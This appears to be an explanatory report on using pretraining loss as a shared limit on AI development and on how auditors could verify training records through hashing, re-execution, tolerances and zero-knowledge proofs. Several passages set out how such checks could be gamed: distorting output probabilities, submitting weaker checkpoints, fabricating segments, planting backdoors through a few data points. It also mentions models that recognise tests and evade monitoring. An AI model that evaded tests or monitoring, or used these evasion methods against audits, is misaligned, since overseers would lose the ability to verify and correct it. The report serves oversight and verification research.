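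*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss in the chart hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Outsiders could not have learned this from benchmark scores. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. The loss then fell considerably between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

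Pachocki wants developers to share their pretraining loss because he thinks most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, surprising abilities appear mainly as models get better at prediction, so a falling loss gives some warning even of abilities that nobody tests for.

Du and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted models' performance on 12 datasets, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. The researchers had to test the models to find that value, because the loss alone would not have revealed it. In response to OpenAI's chart, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

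Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches one half, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the passage and notes that its defenders soon replied that OpenAI was not yet making a specific proposal.

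Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

- Loss values are difficult to compare across companies.
- A loss value is detached from evaluations that a developer could act on.
- Loss does not account for advances outside pretraining.
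- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The floor matters because no model can predict text perfectly. If the floor on OpenAI's test set were 0.6, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable error, but if the floor were 0.3, the same fall would remove a sixth.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Two days after OpenAI published the figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

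A developer with a loss of 0.76 would reach a common limit of 0.70 in less than five months at the later rate, but in nearly three years at the earlier one. The later, steeper trend covers only about nine months, so it is weak evidence about the next few years unless somebody can explain the faster decline.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers the most ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more compute for several models in quick succession. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw considers this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the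 backlog.

A more worrying possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research, in which case the fall could continue or accelerate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But this forecast is not evidence about what happened in February 2026.

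The shape of the curve could also be an artefact of the measurement, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Ord also objects that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their general ability rises. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a reason to take this objection seriously. In its small experiments, better data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because Patel and Han were varying the training data, they compared their models on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text.

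The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, in which Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on code, web text and miscellaneous documents. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, which makes a distortion from code less likely. However, OpenAI's training data may have changed in ways that the open models' data did not.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. If each new token covered 5% more text, equally good predictions would have a loss per token about 5% higher. At a loss of 0.90, the increase would be about 0.045, enough to hide two years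 of progress at the earlier rate.

Outsiders can't choose between these explanations from loss values and dates alone. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

| Possible cause of the faster fall | What a developer could report to test it |
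|---|---|
| Delayed scaling | training compute for each model, the date its pretraining ended, and which models share a pretraining run |
| Faster research, perhaps with AI's help | the loss that each year's methods reach with the same compute |
| More emphasis on code | the share of code in each model's training data, and losses on other kinds of text |
| A small or compromised test set | its size, the margin of error, the dates of the code, and any overlap with training data |
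| A change of tokenizer | the average number of bytes per token for each model |

A company can release several models built on one pretrained model, so 13 points may not represent 13 independent pretraining runs. Release dates can also distort a slope because the delay between pretraining and release varies.

### Anthropic's figures and the effect of reinforcement learning

Anthropic's series runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on an internal measure of capability. The transparency reports that state laws require would not have revealed these models, because developers file those reports only when they release a model.

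METR added Anthropic's series to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's series. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, since a company that never stalled would have no backlog to use up, but the account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

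Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus prefers basing limits on loss rather than compute, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP supports that preference.

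Kaplan also sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
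|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but only 0.002 in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by this measure. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer, which raises benchmark scores without lowering the pretraining loss.

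The trends in loss and capability don't match over time either. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, according to a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its capability scores sped up. Two capability indices show no change in trend to match the faster fall in loss in February 2026. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. They published this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

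Ivanov estimated how much capability improves when loss stays the same, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its loss (corrected for the tokenizer) and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would have continued without any improvement in loss.

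If closed models behave similarly, freezing pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since companies under a limit would have to rely on later training and more compute per answer. Still, this estimate is more useful to a regulator than the pairs of models in the table, which show that the gap can be large but not how large it usually is.

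### How a limit on loss could fail

A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes this as the second drawback Kaplan raises and says that evading a limit this way would cost a company almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

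In a less conspicuous version, a developer could lower every probability from GPT-4.5 by 10% and give the remainder to a token that never occurs in real text. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, from 0.876 to 0.981, close to the loss of GPT-3.5. Software that ignored the useless token would get the same answers as before.

An auditor who could see the probabilities would notice this trick immediately. Other changes would be harder to judge because a company might have good technical reasons for them. For example, it might train its model to predict several tokens at a time, or add data that raises the loss on the test set. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training algorithms and inspect the datasets. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would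 be easy but thinks that most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss.

None of this is a reason to suspect the published figures. No limit applied to either company, so neither had this motive to overstate its loss. A company that wants to impress investors would prefer to report a low loss.

The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that one of today's pretrained models could become a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help to build stronger AI without crossing the limit.

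They also worry about methods that companies discover during a slowdown but don't use. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit is relaxed, and capabilities would jump. Almost every proposal to slow AI has some version of this problem.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They think a temporary delay is still worthwhile, that people would probably notice flagrant gaming, and that a first standard could be improved later. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the stockpiling of unused methods. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance, and Pachocki did not name one. If that party had to inspect code and data to detect gaming, enforcing a limit on loss would require far more disclosure than publishing the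 loss.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability would at least have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. All three take more judgement to measure than loss does.

### Why values do not compare across companies

Companies report loss per token, but they divide text into tokens differently. A fairer unit is the number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text:

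bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Losses computed with natural logarithms are in nats, and dividing them by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts them to bits.

| Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 nat | 4 | 1.0 ÷ (0.693 × 4) = 0.36 |
| 0.8 nats | 3 | 0.8 ÷ (0.693 × 3) = 0.38 |

The model with a loss of 0.8 compresses the text less well, although its loss looks better. It makes more predictions for the same passage, and each is easier because it covers less text.

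Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A common limit of 0.70 nats per token would therefore stop an Anthropic model earlier than an equally good OpenAI model. The correction is simple, as defenders of the proposal replied, but it requires each company to report its bytes per token.

No such formula can correct for different test texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, and a codebase with many repeated passages gives a lower loss than one with few. According to oaoage, this means that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

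Even the rates at which the two companies' losses fall are hard to compare. The same improvement of 0.04 bits per byte a year would appear as a fall of 0.11 nats per token with four-byte tokens, but 0.08 with three-byte tokens. Loss measured on more repetitive text would also have less room to improve. It is safest to compare timing, such as whether both companies' losses began to fall faster in the same quarter.

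### What a shared test set would fix

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all frontier companies. Ivanov's work supports this view. Working alone, Ivanov assembled nine datasets, all from after the 19 models' knowledge cutoffs, and put the losses on a common scale. Losses on single datasets agreed less closely than averages over several, so a shared test should include many kinds of text.

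Such a test would remove the differences in text and tokenizer. If the third party kept the text secret and replaced it regularly, companies could not train on it. A large enough set would also address the complaint that OpenAI's was too small. The third party would need access to each model right after pretraining, whereas customers normally get only the finished one. If a company ran the test on its own machines, it would see the text, so each round would need new material.

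A shared test set would not make the comparison completely fair. A model trained mainly on code would still do well on code and worse on medical papers, and its average would depend on how much weight the third party gave each. The test would also not measure what a model learns after pretraining, so the third party should publish a capability score for the finished model next to the loss.

Even if a third party held the test text, a developer could still distort the model's probabilities or submit an earlier, weaker checkpoint to keep the loss above a limit. To rule out an earlier checkpoint, the third party would need evidence that the weights it tested came from the end of the run the developer reported.

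## Keeping a training record that an auditor can re-run

A training transcript can link the weights being tested to the reported run. The transcript's last checkpoint has to match those weights, and training from each earlier checkpoint has to produce the next one. An auditor can check the steps between checkpoints by re-running segments of training, a method called re-execution.

Researchers have been working since 2021 on training records that an auditor can re-run, and they mostly agree on the procedure. But they have tested it only on models far smaller than the one in the example run, and an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights.

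### The procedure

1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, the settings and the dataset. A public rule then generates the random seed, the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer files a commitment to all of these with the auditor or regulator.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, including the optimiser's state, and regularly files commitments to the checkpoints.
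3. Once the commitments are on file, the auditor picks segments at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment, and the auditor confirms that they match the commitments.
5. The auditor loads the first checkpoint, repeats the 100 steps with the same data and settings, and measures how far the result is from the second checkpoint.
6. The auditor accepts the segment if the difference is within a tolerance fixed in advance.

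A commitment here is a hash, a value of about 32 bytes computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer can combine the hashes of all 10,000 checkpoints in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one hash remains. Filing that hash commits the developer to every checkpoint. To show that a particular checkpoint belongs to the set, the developer supplies 14 other hashes, less than half a kilobyte in total.

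The auditor must choose which segments to re-run after the developer has filed the training record. A developer who knew the choice in advance could report those segments honestly and falsify the rest. The auditor should therefore select segments using a random number that nobody could have known before the filing, such as the result of a public lottery.

The auditor also checks that the segments form a single chain. The first checkpoint must match the initial weights generated from the seed, each segment must start at the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint must be the finished model. The auditor can check this by comparing hashes, which takes almost no computing.

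Real training runs depart from their plans. When PaLM's engineers skipped data after a loss spike, they changed the data order, and an auditor with only the original order could not have reproduced what followed. A developer can avoid some of these problems by writing its response to spikes into the training code. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training software skipped five steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5. This happened twice in 80,957 steps, and anyone who repeats the run will skip the same steps. If engineers intervene by hand, the developer should file a dated amendment before resuming training.

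### How many segments to re-run

Suppose 100 of the example run's 10,000 segments are false, meaning that a re-run would give a clearly different result. Each random draw has a 0.99 probability of missing them, so the probability of finding at least one in k draws is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This reaches 95% after about 300 draws.

| False segments | Re-runs for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run | Time on 1,000 chips |
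|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 | 3% | 8 days |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 26% | 68 days |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% | 247 days |

The times assume the same chips and 40% utilisation as before. Sampling is good at catching a developer that invented a large part of the record, but bad at catching one that changed a single segment. This gap is serious because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to re-run different steps until together they have covered the whole run. This could work for an open model like theirs, but a commercial developer would be unlikely to send pieces of its data and weights to volunteers.

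### What to store

A checkpoint that an auditor can restart from is much larger than the weights alone. A common allowance is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, the gradient and the optimiser's running averages. At that size, each checkpoint of the example run takes 1.6 terabytes, and all 10,000 take 16 petabytes. Open-1B's format needs about 10 bytes per parameter, which would reduce the total to 10 petabytes.

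At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storing 16 petabytes costs about $3.8 million a year. Pretraining takes 6.25 million chip-hours, which cost $12.5 million at $2 each, so a year of storage would add about 30% to that cost.

Saving a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps cuts storage to 1.6 petabytes but makes the audit harder. If the false part is a single stretch of 10,000 steps, it now fills only 10 of 1,000 segments. The auditor would have to re-run about 258 of these longer segments, or 26% of the run instead of 3%.

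*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) proposes a better way to save space. The developer commits to one block of checkpoints at a time, the auditor draws from that block, and the developer deletes the checkpoints the auditor did not need. In the paper's experiments, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. *SciCheck* also points out that if the auditor draws a fixed number of segments and reveals them block by block, the developer will know when the last draw has passed and can fabricate the rest. The auditor can avoid this by choosing each segment independently, with the same small probability.

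For the example run, the developer could commit to blocks of 100 checkpoints, and the auditor could choose each segment with a probability of 3%. The chance that the auditor misses all 100 false segments would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer would need 160 terabytes of storage for the current block and about 960 terabytes for the chosen segments, or about 1.1 petabytes in all.

But it would delete about 94% of the checkpoints, including most of those around any stage boundary. It should therefore also keep the weights alone from every tenth checkpoint. These add 200 terabytes and are enough to repeat the structural measurements later.

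### From ownership disputes to oversight

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced re-execution mainly to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The real owner could produce the checkpoints, the settings and a list of the data in each batch, while a thief would have only the final weights. The verifier repeats some of the recorded steps and accepts small differences in the results. A company could also use the method to check training it had outsourced. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a valid record takes at least as much computation as training, but forged records have since passed verification in early schemes of this kind.

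Shavit explains that a regulator has a harder problem, because a developer, unlike a thief, starts with the true record and may be willing to spend more than the cost of the original run to hide something. His 2023 design therefore collects evidence from the chips themselves. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random times, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and records a hash of the copy. An inspector can later read the hash and demand a transcript that leads to those weights. Re-running segments shows only that a record is self-consistent, so the design uses these snapshots to connect the record to what a physical chip was doing.

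Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each saving a snapshot about once every ten days, and training runs are limited to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit estimates that inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice the limit. If the limit were about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections a year would be enough.

Many chips already in use lack the security features this approach needs. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory and recognise whether the chip was training a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges for this approach, so a reporting rule drafted now should not rely on it.

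Baker and colleagues say an auditor needs to establish that a training record is both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running it produces the stated weights, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced it without doing the training it describes. Re-running segments tests only whether the record is faithful. The auditor also has to inspect the code, since re-running code written to deceive just repeats whatever it does. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code computes a gradient from the data and applies a simple update rule.

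### Testing which data the model saw

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to make a training transcript harder to fake. In one, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a short random number to get the seed, which determines the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated order, so the developer can't arrange the data to suit a false record.

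They also found a cheap test for whether a model had trained on the stated data. A language model briefly remembers text that it has just trained on. For any piece of text, they define

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on this text

If a checkpoint has a loss of 1.80 on held-out text and 1.77 on text from the latest segment, the memorisation is the difference, 0.03. In a genuine record, memorisation of a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint that ends the segment, then fades. The auditor computes memorisation for a small sample of the data at neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs any segment whose peak is missing or in the wrong place.

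For the main experiments, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The peak appeared where they expected and was clearer in larger models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when updates get smaller.

To test for omissions, the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. A version of the test that read only 1% of the data distinguished even small omissions from honest training. It could not detect additions, because an auditor can't test for text that nobody has disclosed. However, adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of a different kind, made the weights move unusually far during the segment, so the auditor would know to re-run it. Small additions can escape both tests, and the researchers say their method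 can't yet detect backdoors.

Checking every segment this way uses about 1.3% of training compute. For the example run's pretraining, that is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute needed to re-run 300 segments.

The seed rule does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data as it trains. A developer could still file a hash of each batch of attempts before training on it, but this would not make the order random. This is a large gap, because reinforcement learning uses about 14% of the example run's compute and may teach the abilities that a regulator cares about most.

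### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives 0, because their sum rounds back to −65,504. Chips split long sums into parts and combine them in different orders. On one short calculation, Nvidia's L40S chip gives 0 and its A100 gives 0.0020. Over a training run, such differences can build up and produce different weights.

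Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Ordinary software divides the data according to the number of machines, so a job that resumes on fewer machines after a failure may process the data in a different order.

The auditor of the example run would probably face all of these problems at once, because it would be repeating work done on 16,384 chips with perhaps 1,000 chips, possibly of another type. It therefore needs either to tolerate the differences that would arise even if the developer reported honestly, or to have a way to remove them.

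### How a tolerance weakens the check

A common way to compare the two results is to divide the distance between them by the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance from re-run result to filed checkpoint ÷ distance from starting checkpoint to re-run result

An error of 0.01 means that the re-run ended 1% of the segment's own movement away from the filed checkpoint.

Nguyen and colleagues used this measure on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's honest re-runs. For an image classifier whose calculations don't repeat exactly on a GPU, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed even though only 35 of its 50 steps had actually been computed, because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

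Most of the false records that passed did so because the verifier re-ran only ten segments of each run and missed the fabricated ones. When 10% of a run was fabricated, it accepted 31% to 47% of the records, roughly as the sampling formula predicts. It accepted 2% to 4% when 30% was fabricated, and none when half was. Overall, the system scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, which combines the share of false runs it caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. It wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

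*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that longer segments make the problem worse. The paper studies fine-tuning that a company outsources to an untrusted provider. In its hardest test, the provider knows the acceptance rule and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the tolerance allows. The test used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, of which the provider trained about 25 million.

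| Steps per segment | Attacks that succeed when the auditor compares weights | Attacks that succeed when the auditor compares gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

The gradient comparison is OVIG's own method. The auditor computes the gradient at the re-run's endpoint and at the filed checkpoint, using the same batch of data, then compares the whole spread of differences with a boundary measured in honest re-runs on ten types of GPU. Checking the whole spread is more likely to reveal a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide.

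For a modelled run of a million steps, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes (in binary units). Checking 5% of the run increased total computation by 14.3%.

These are the best results so far for re-running with a tolerance, but the method is not ready for frontier pretraining. In the largest test of honest re-runs, the provider trained about 1 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in the example run. Su and colleagues leave out attacks on the optimiser's state and warn that a boundary may not remain valid after large changes to the model or hardware. A regulator would want trials on pretraining before relying on the method.

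A tolerance also produces false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused a boundary under new conditions, it rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average. If rejections were independent, an honest developer with 300 segments under audit would have about a 15% chance of at least one rejection. The auditor should respond to a rejection by repeating the segment, preferably on the original type of chip, before suggesting fraud. A tolerance can also miss false segments. If it lets half of them pass, the auditor needs about 600 re-runs instead of 300 for the same confidence.

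The auditor should set the tolerance, or at least repeat the honest re-runs used to set it, because a developer with something to hide would prefer a wide tolerance.

### Re-running without a tolerance

An auditor can check Open-1B's training without a tolerance, because anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 chips, using software that performs every sum in a fixed order, both within each chip and between machines. The data order does not depend on the number of machines. The run took place in seven stretches, and after each restart the team confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

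The software ran about five times slower than standard optimised software, so the example run's pretraining would take about 80 days instead of 16 on the same chips. Few commercial developers would accept that delay. To recover some speed, the team trained with 8-bit arithmetic, but the loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the slowdown should be avoidable. Computing the hashes took about 6 of the typical 28 seconds per step, and the team plans to move that work onto the chips.

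*Hawkeye* takes the opposite approach and leaves the developer's software unchanged. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. It reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly, and the auditor only needs to know which chip the developer used. This shifts the extra work to the auditor, whose processor is much slower than a GPU. Matrix multiplication is only part of a training step, so somebody would still have to reproduce the remaining operations and the sums across thousands of chips.

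In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) exactly re-runs inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs, by imitating one Nvidia chip on another. The rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software produced the output. The method does not cover training, but it might help with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its attempts through inference.

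### Screening a record before re-running it

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so the auditor should first apply tests that need little compute to the whole record, such as the memorisation test and checks on the run's dynamics. It can then re-run the segments that look odd, along with the randomly chosen ones.

*SciCheck* includes a "statistical judge" that examines the loss, the gradient norm, the change in the weights and about a dozen other statistics for every step. It compares them with a reference run that the verifier has trained. Its most useful statistic measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in sign:

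effective signal = (average gradient entry)² ÷ (average squared gradient entry)

If a cheating developer reverses the sign of a share s of the entries at random, the average shrinks to 1 − 2s of its original value, while the squares stay the same. The effective signal therefore falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Reversing 30% of the entries leaves 16% of the signal, well below the judge's cutoff of 40% of the reference value. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and this check missed most of those runs.

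Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the best statistical detector ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The developer supplies the statistics it checks, so the developer can supply ones that look honest. Verification, including the verifier's reference run, also cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, which no regulator could afford for a frontier run.

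Baker and colleagues list several tests that need no reference run. The weights should not jump between checkpoints, and the gradients should not be nearly identical. The loss should also fall smoothly and ever more slowly across successive checkpoints, as scaling laws predict. Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise and that nobody knows which set of tests would be enough to rule out a false record.

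Open-1B's published results show how imprecise the scaling-law test could be. After the first 5 billion tokens, its held-out loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 3.44 × T^−0.050

where T is the number of training tokens in billions. At 50 billion tokens, the formula gives 2.83, but the measured loss was 2.78. The difference of 0.05 is as large as the whole improvement over the second half of the run, from 2.63 to 2.58. A test this loose could expose implausibly fast progress, but it would not reveal a modest change to the data or a few missing segments.

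The training loss would be an even worse basis for the test. Open-1B's average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens, while the held-out loss kept falling. The auditor should therefore run the committed checkpoints on its own text and measure the loss.

Shavit adds that the auditor can keep some of its tests secret, much as nuclear inspectors do. The developer has to commit to its record before it knows how the auditor will examine it, which should deter some cheating even if no single test is reliable.

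### Structural measurements as a screen

Structural measurements might also help to screen a record, though none of these schemes tests this. For example, if induction heads appeared outside their usual range of training tokens, the auditor would have a reason to re-run the segments around that point. The auditor could take these measurements from the committed checkpoints instead of relying on the developer's statistics.

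Later in training, the size of the weights may offer other landmarks. In Open-1B, the weights that control which tokens the attention heads attend to stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion tokens, and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) hardly changed after about 250 billion. But these landmarks depend on the training settings, and one run can't show how much they vary between honestly reported runs.

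Structural screening might reveal missing or invented training, but it probably could not show that the developer had lied about the data, because a model trained on forbidden data would probably form induction heads at about the same time as any other. Open-1B would be a good test case for structural screening because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could replace some segments with false ones and see whether structural measurements reveal any that the loss and the weight changes miss.

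Auditors can already use the transcript to check structural reports in another way. If the example developer reports a stage boundary at step 350,000, the auditor can ask for the committed checkpoints on either side and repeat the LLC estimates. With the lighter sampling, each estimate takes a fifth as much compute as re-running one segment. The auditor would still need access to the weights, either directly or inside a neutral data centre.

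## Proving facts about a run without revealing its contents

To repeat one 100-step segment of the example run, an auditor needs two full checkpoints, 1.5 billion tokens of training data and the developer's code. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model, so sharing even one late segment reveals most of what the developer wants to protect.

There are three ways to check a claim without handing over these files. The developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. It could use trusted hardware, chips that sign a record of which program they ran. Or it could take the files to a neutral data centre, a site both sides trust to run the check and keep the files from leaving.

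| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | a stated calculation on committed data gave the stated result | a chip ran an approved program on files with known hashes | the result of a test that the auditor ran |
| Whom to trust | the designers of the proof system and its software | the chip's maker and whoever holds the signing keys | the site's staff and the makers of its equipment |
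| Extra computing | thousands of times the original calculation | 11–36% in one fine-tuning system | the re-run itself, or 3% of pretraining for 300 segments |
| Readiness | single steps and single checkpoints | small tasks and fine-tuning | ordinary computing, but somebody has to build the site |

### A proof of one gradient step

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and is trained on one example with input x = 3 and correct answer t = 5. The model predicts 2 × 3 = 6, so its error is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

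The developer can prove that it carried out this step correctly while keeping every number secret:

1. **Commitment.** The developer files commitments to the old weight, the example, the new weight and the values in between. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must also reveal nothing about the value. A plain hash would not hide a number as easy to guess as 2, so the developer adds a long random number before hashing.
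2. **Equations.** Both sides agree on equations for the step. Most proof systems use whole numbers, so the developer stores the new weight as u = 17 tenths. With p for the prediction, e for the error and g for the gradient, the equations are p = w × x, e = p − t, g = e × x and u = 10w − g.
3. **Proof.** Let d₁ to d₄ be the differences between the two sides of each equation. The auditor picks a random number r, and the developer proves that d₁ + d₂r + d₃r² + d₄r³ = 0 without revealing the differences.
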